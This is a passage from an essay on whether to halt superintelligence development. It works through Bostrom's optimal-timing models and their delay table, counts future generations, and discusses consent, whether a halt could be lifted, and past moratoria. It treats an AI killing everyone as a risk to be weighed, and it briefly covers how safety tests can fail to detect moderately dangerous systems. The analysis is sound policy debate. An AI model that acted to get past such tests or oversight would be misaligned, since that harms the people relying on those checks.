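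The most important assumption is that superintelligence would abolish death. Most people who die in a given year are old, and ordinary medical progress would give them a few more years, not centuries. If it gave each of them ten years, and extinction took about 40 from the average person, the break-even point would fall from 7 points to about 2. Delay also does less harm if medicine improves during the halt, which some of the proposals allow for. Yudkowsky was willing to exempt AIs trained only on biology, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated anything.

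The calculation also treats all deaths alike, whether they are caused by old age or by a machine that a company chose to switch on. It leaves out everyone not yet born. It assumes that a halt would delay superintelligence by ten years, and that the builders of the first superintelligence could not have used those years better by working on it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that delay does harm. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who otherwise has months to live. Even a large risk of dying in surgery may be worth taking for such a patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because everyone now alive is already going to die, whereas people who play Russian roulette are safe until they pick up the gun.

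In his simplest calculation, the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

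Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom admits that most would refuse even a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But the choice between launching now and never launching is artificial anyway. His next model lets people wait while research makes AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which that risk falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. The best delay, in years, is

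(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research barely advances, waiting is pointless, and if it advances very fast, waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Under the formula, even the best time to launch carries a surprisingly high risk. In the middle column, it comes when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, whatever that chance was at the start.

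One of Bostrom's assumptions makes waiting look worse than it is. To give people an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, more than three times the real figure. In his model about 22% of the population dies within ten years, but the true number is closer to 7%. The average is right in the long run, because today's young people will grow old, but the constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate of 0.73% raises the best delay from 8 months to about 12 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from 9 years to 20. These longer delays are somewhat too high, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, even if only present lives count, a halt of a decade or more is easier to defend than his paper suggests.

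Bostrom tries many variations. Caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, and expecting a much better life afterwards favours speed. He also argues that the worst-off have the most to gain from an early launch, since the old and sick can't wait and the poor have less to lose. He doesn't think any of this settles what governments should do.

### Counting future generations

Twenty-three years earlier, Bostrom had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread to other stars. On his most cautious figures, every second of delay in spreading loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He argued that a person who wants as many good lives as possible should still focus on safety and care hardly at all about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades makes almost no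 difference, but extinction would lose all future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

On those terms, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. When only people now alive were counted, it had to lower the risk by about 7 points. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore differ by a factor of several million in how much risk reduction they require from a halt, only because they disagree about whether the unborn count.

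Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent. In a section of the 2003 paper, he concluded that people who care mainly about those who exist or will exist anyway would have to balance safety against speed. He works out that case in the 2026 paper. In the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover future generations too, but left them out because the text was getting too long.

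Bostrom's 2003 argument does not support a permanent halt. He counted anything that permanently and drastically reduced humanity's potential as an existential disaster, even if nobody died. If reaching the stars requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would lose most of the future it was supposed to protect. People who justify a very long halt by appealing to future generations must therefore be confident that someone will eventually lift it.

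Few people hold either view in its pure form. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Someone replied that they want their parents to have happy lives too, which favours an earlier launch. The reply is fair about families, but it doesn't address the wish for the world to go on, which many people hold regardless of their own life expectancy.

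### Whether a halt prevents its own correction

The table of delays suggests that a halt can remove the main reason for having one if it also stops research. By Bostrom's figures, with a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best delay is nine years. If the halt slows that improvement to 1% a year, because researchers can no longer build the systems they need to study, the best delay is zero.

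How much a halt would slow safety work is disputed. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them, so an early halt would come when extra time is least useful. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before using it widely. But if alignment has to work on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky argues, the period Bostrom is counting on is the most dangerous one, and a laboratory that has just built AGI ahead of its rivals will be under great pressure not to pause.

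The texts differ a lot on this point. The pause letter would have stopped only the largest training runs. The Statement covers only superintelligence, so researchers could keep gathering evidence from weaker systems. Yudkowsky's falling cap on computing would stop more and more experiments. A permanent ban on superintelligence that also covers AGI would forbid the experiments Bostrom considers most useful. Mill's complaint about people who assume an opinion is true in order to prevent its refutation applies much more to the last two proposals than to the first two.

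Even with free access to a system, the evidence might not settle the matter. One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests that a dangerous system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Such tests can pick out terrible systems but not moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would do so 33% of the time. A panel that saw five passes would learn little about which of the two it had. In the model, deciding on the evidence still works better than fixing a date in advance, which favours the Statement's approach over both the pause letter and 2040.

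### Consent to the risk

Defenders of a halt, when accused of deciding for everyone, reply that the companies building superintelligence are already doing so, without asking the 8.2 billion people who would die if it went wrong. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent".

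Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses the operation for himself. Launching a superintelligence is more like operating on everyone in the world at once, including healthy children and people who have said no. Bostrom himself shows that interests conflict, since a sick 80-year-old may gain from an early launch that is a bad bet for a healthy child. A surgeon could not justify operating on the child by averaging the child's interests with the 80-year-old's.

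Older people don't always want what Bostrom's model recommends for them, either. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, worries about an AI killing him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Opponents can reply that a halt also imposes a loss on some people. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses her only chance of a cure because other people voted to wait. That loss is real, and the pause letter, the article and the Statement do not mention it. But her position differs from that of someone killed by a superintelligence. Her illness would have killed her anyway, and nobody owes her a cure that requires endangering everybody else. Most countries already refuse patients drugs that might harm only the patients themselves.

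The argument from consent therefore helps the defenders only if the public backs the halt itself. Of the three best-known texts, only the Statement makes public support a condition, and it does so for ending the ban, not for starting it.

### Whether anyone could lift the halt

The defenders' other main argument is that people can lift a mistaken halt and get superintelligence some years late, but cannot undo the extinction that would follow if the builders are wrong. For humanity as a whole this is a very strong reason to prefer waiting. It does not hold for the 60 million people who die in each year of the halt, because their deaths are also irreversible.

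A halt without an end date also assumes that someone will lift it when the time comes. Bostrom describes how it might become permanent even if nobody intended that. On the chosen day the launch still looks frightening, so those in charge postpone it, and they do the same on the next date. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor very ill have little personal reason to hurry, and by the time they grow old, younger people with the same incentives will have replaced them. Competition would normally end the delays, but an international body that controlled all the large computers would have no competitors.

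A halt also needs people and equipment to enforce it, and these could outlast its purpose. Inspectors who have spent twenty years searching for hidden chips will have careers and budgets to protect, and will honestly believe that the danger is still there. Bostrom fears that a tightly enforced global ban could drift towards totalitarian rule. He is less worried about a pause by a single leading company, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A halt that leaves some countries out is easier to end, but those countries can build the superintelligence that everyone else has agreed not to build.

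The record of earlier moratoria is mixed. In 1974 American biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The American pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted three years. In both cases the scientists wanted to resume. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990, but the ban is still in force. Some whale populations have recovered, but many member countries now oppose whaling on principle. A halt to superintelligence could also be either temporary or permanent. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that makes superintelligence shameful, and a popular campaign for a ban may well have that effect.

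As a rough calculation, suppose that building superintelligence today has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and that a 30-year halt would lower this to 10%. Suppose also that each year the halt has a 1% chance of becoming impossible to lift, and that losing superintelligence forever is half as bad as extinction. The halt then has a 26% chance of becoming permanent. Its expected harm is about 20% of an extinction, compared with 50% for building now, so the halt is clearly better.

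For someone who puts the risk at 15% today and 5% after the halt, the same calculation gives 17% with the halt and 15% without it. If the yearly chance of getting stuck is 0.2%, the figure with the halt drops to 8%, and the halt is again the better choice. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the people who die while waiting. But for anyone who thinks the danger is moderate, the design of the institutions matters about as much as the danger itself.

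### What each side has to be sure of

Even if only people now alive count, a 10% or 20% risk that superintelligence would kill everyone is enough to justify a halt, provided that ten years of work would cut that risk by 6 or 7 percentage points. Supporters therefore do not need MIRI's near-certainty, but they do need to be fairly confident that the time would produce real progress in safety, and that whoever ran the halt would be able and willing to end it. Both depend on institutions as much as on AI, and the Statement and Yudkowsky's article say almost nothing about either.

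In his review, Alexander warns about acting without that confidence. Governments that feared overpopulation forcibly sterilised millions of people to prevent a disaster that never came, and a truly serious global response would have been far worse. As an example of the opposite mistake, he cites the experts who told the public early in 2020 not to worry about a virus that was obviously going to spread. He doesn't think any simple rule separates the two cases, but he blames the harm done by the population programmes on their violence and illiberality, not on the decision to prepare. By that standard, a halt that relies on inspections and licences is much easier to justify than one that relies on airstrikes.

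People who want to go ahead have to be sure of more than people who want a halt. They must believe either that the risk is already down to a few per cent or that waiting would not reduce it much. They must expect superintelligence to bring its medical benefits quickly and to nearly everyone. They must also think it is acceptable to impose this risk on people who have refused it. If they are wrong about the risk, there will be no second attempt, so they should be much surer of their view of it than a supporter of a ten-year halt needs to be of the opposite view.

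This reasoning supports a halt with a known way to end it much better than an indefinite one. Some critics would prepare for a halt without starting one. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* backs creating an "off switch", the ability to stop AI development when necessary, but calls a long halt "both expensive and risky". Another option is a ban that specifies who decides whether to lift it and comes up for a vote every few years.

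Somebody would still have to choose what happens if the vote is deadlocked. If the ban lapses unless legislators renew it, an unrelated dispute could restart the race to superintelligence. If it continues unless they repeal it, a minority could keep it in place long after most people wanted it gone. People who put the risk of extinction at 50% will reasonably want the ban to continue by default, and those who put it at 5% will want it to lapse.
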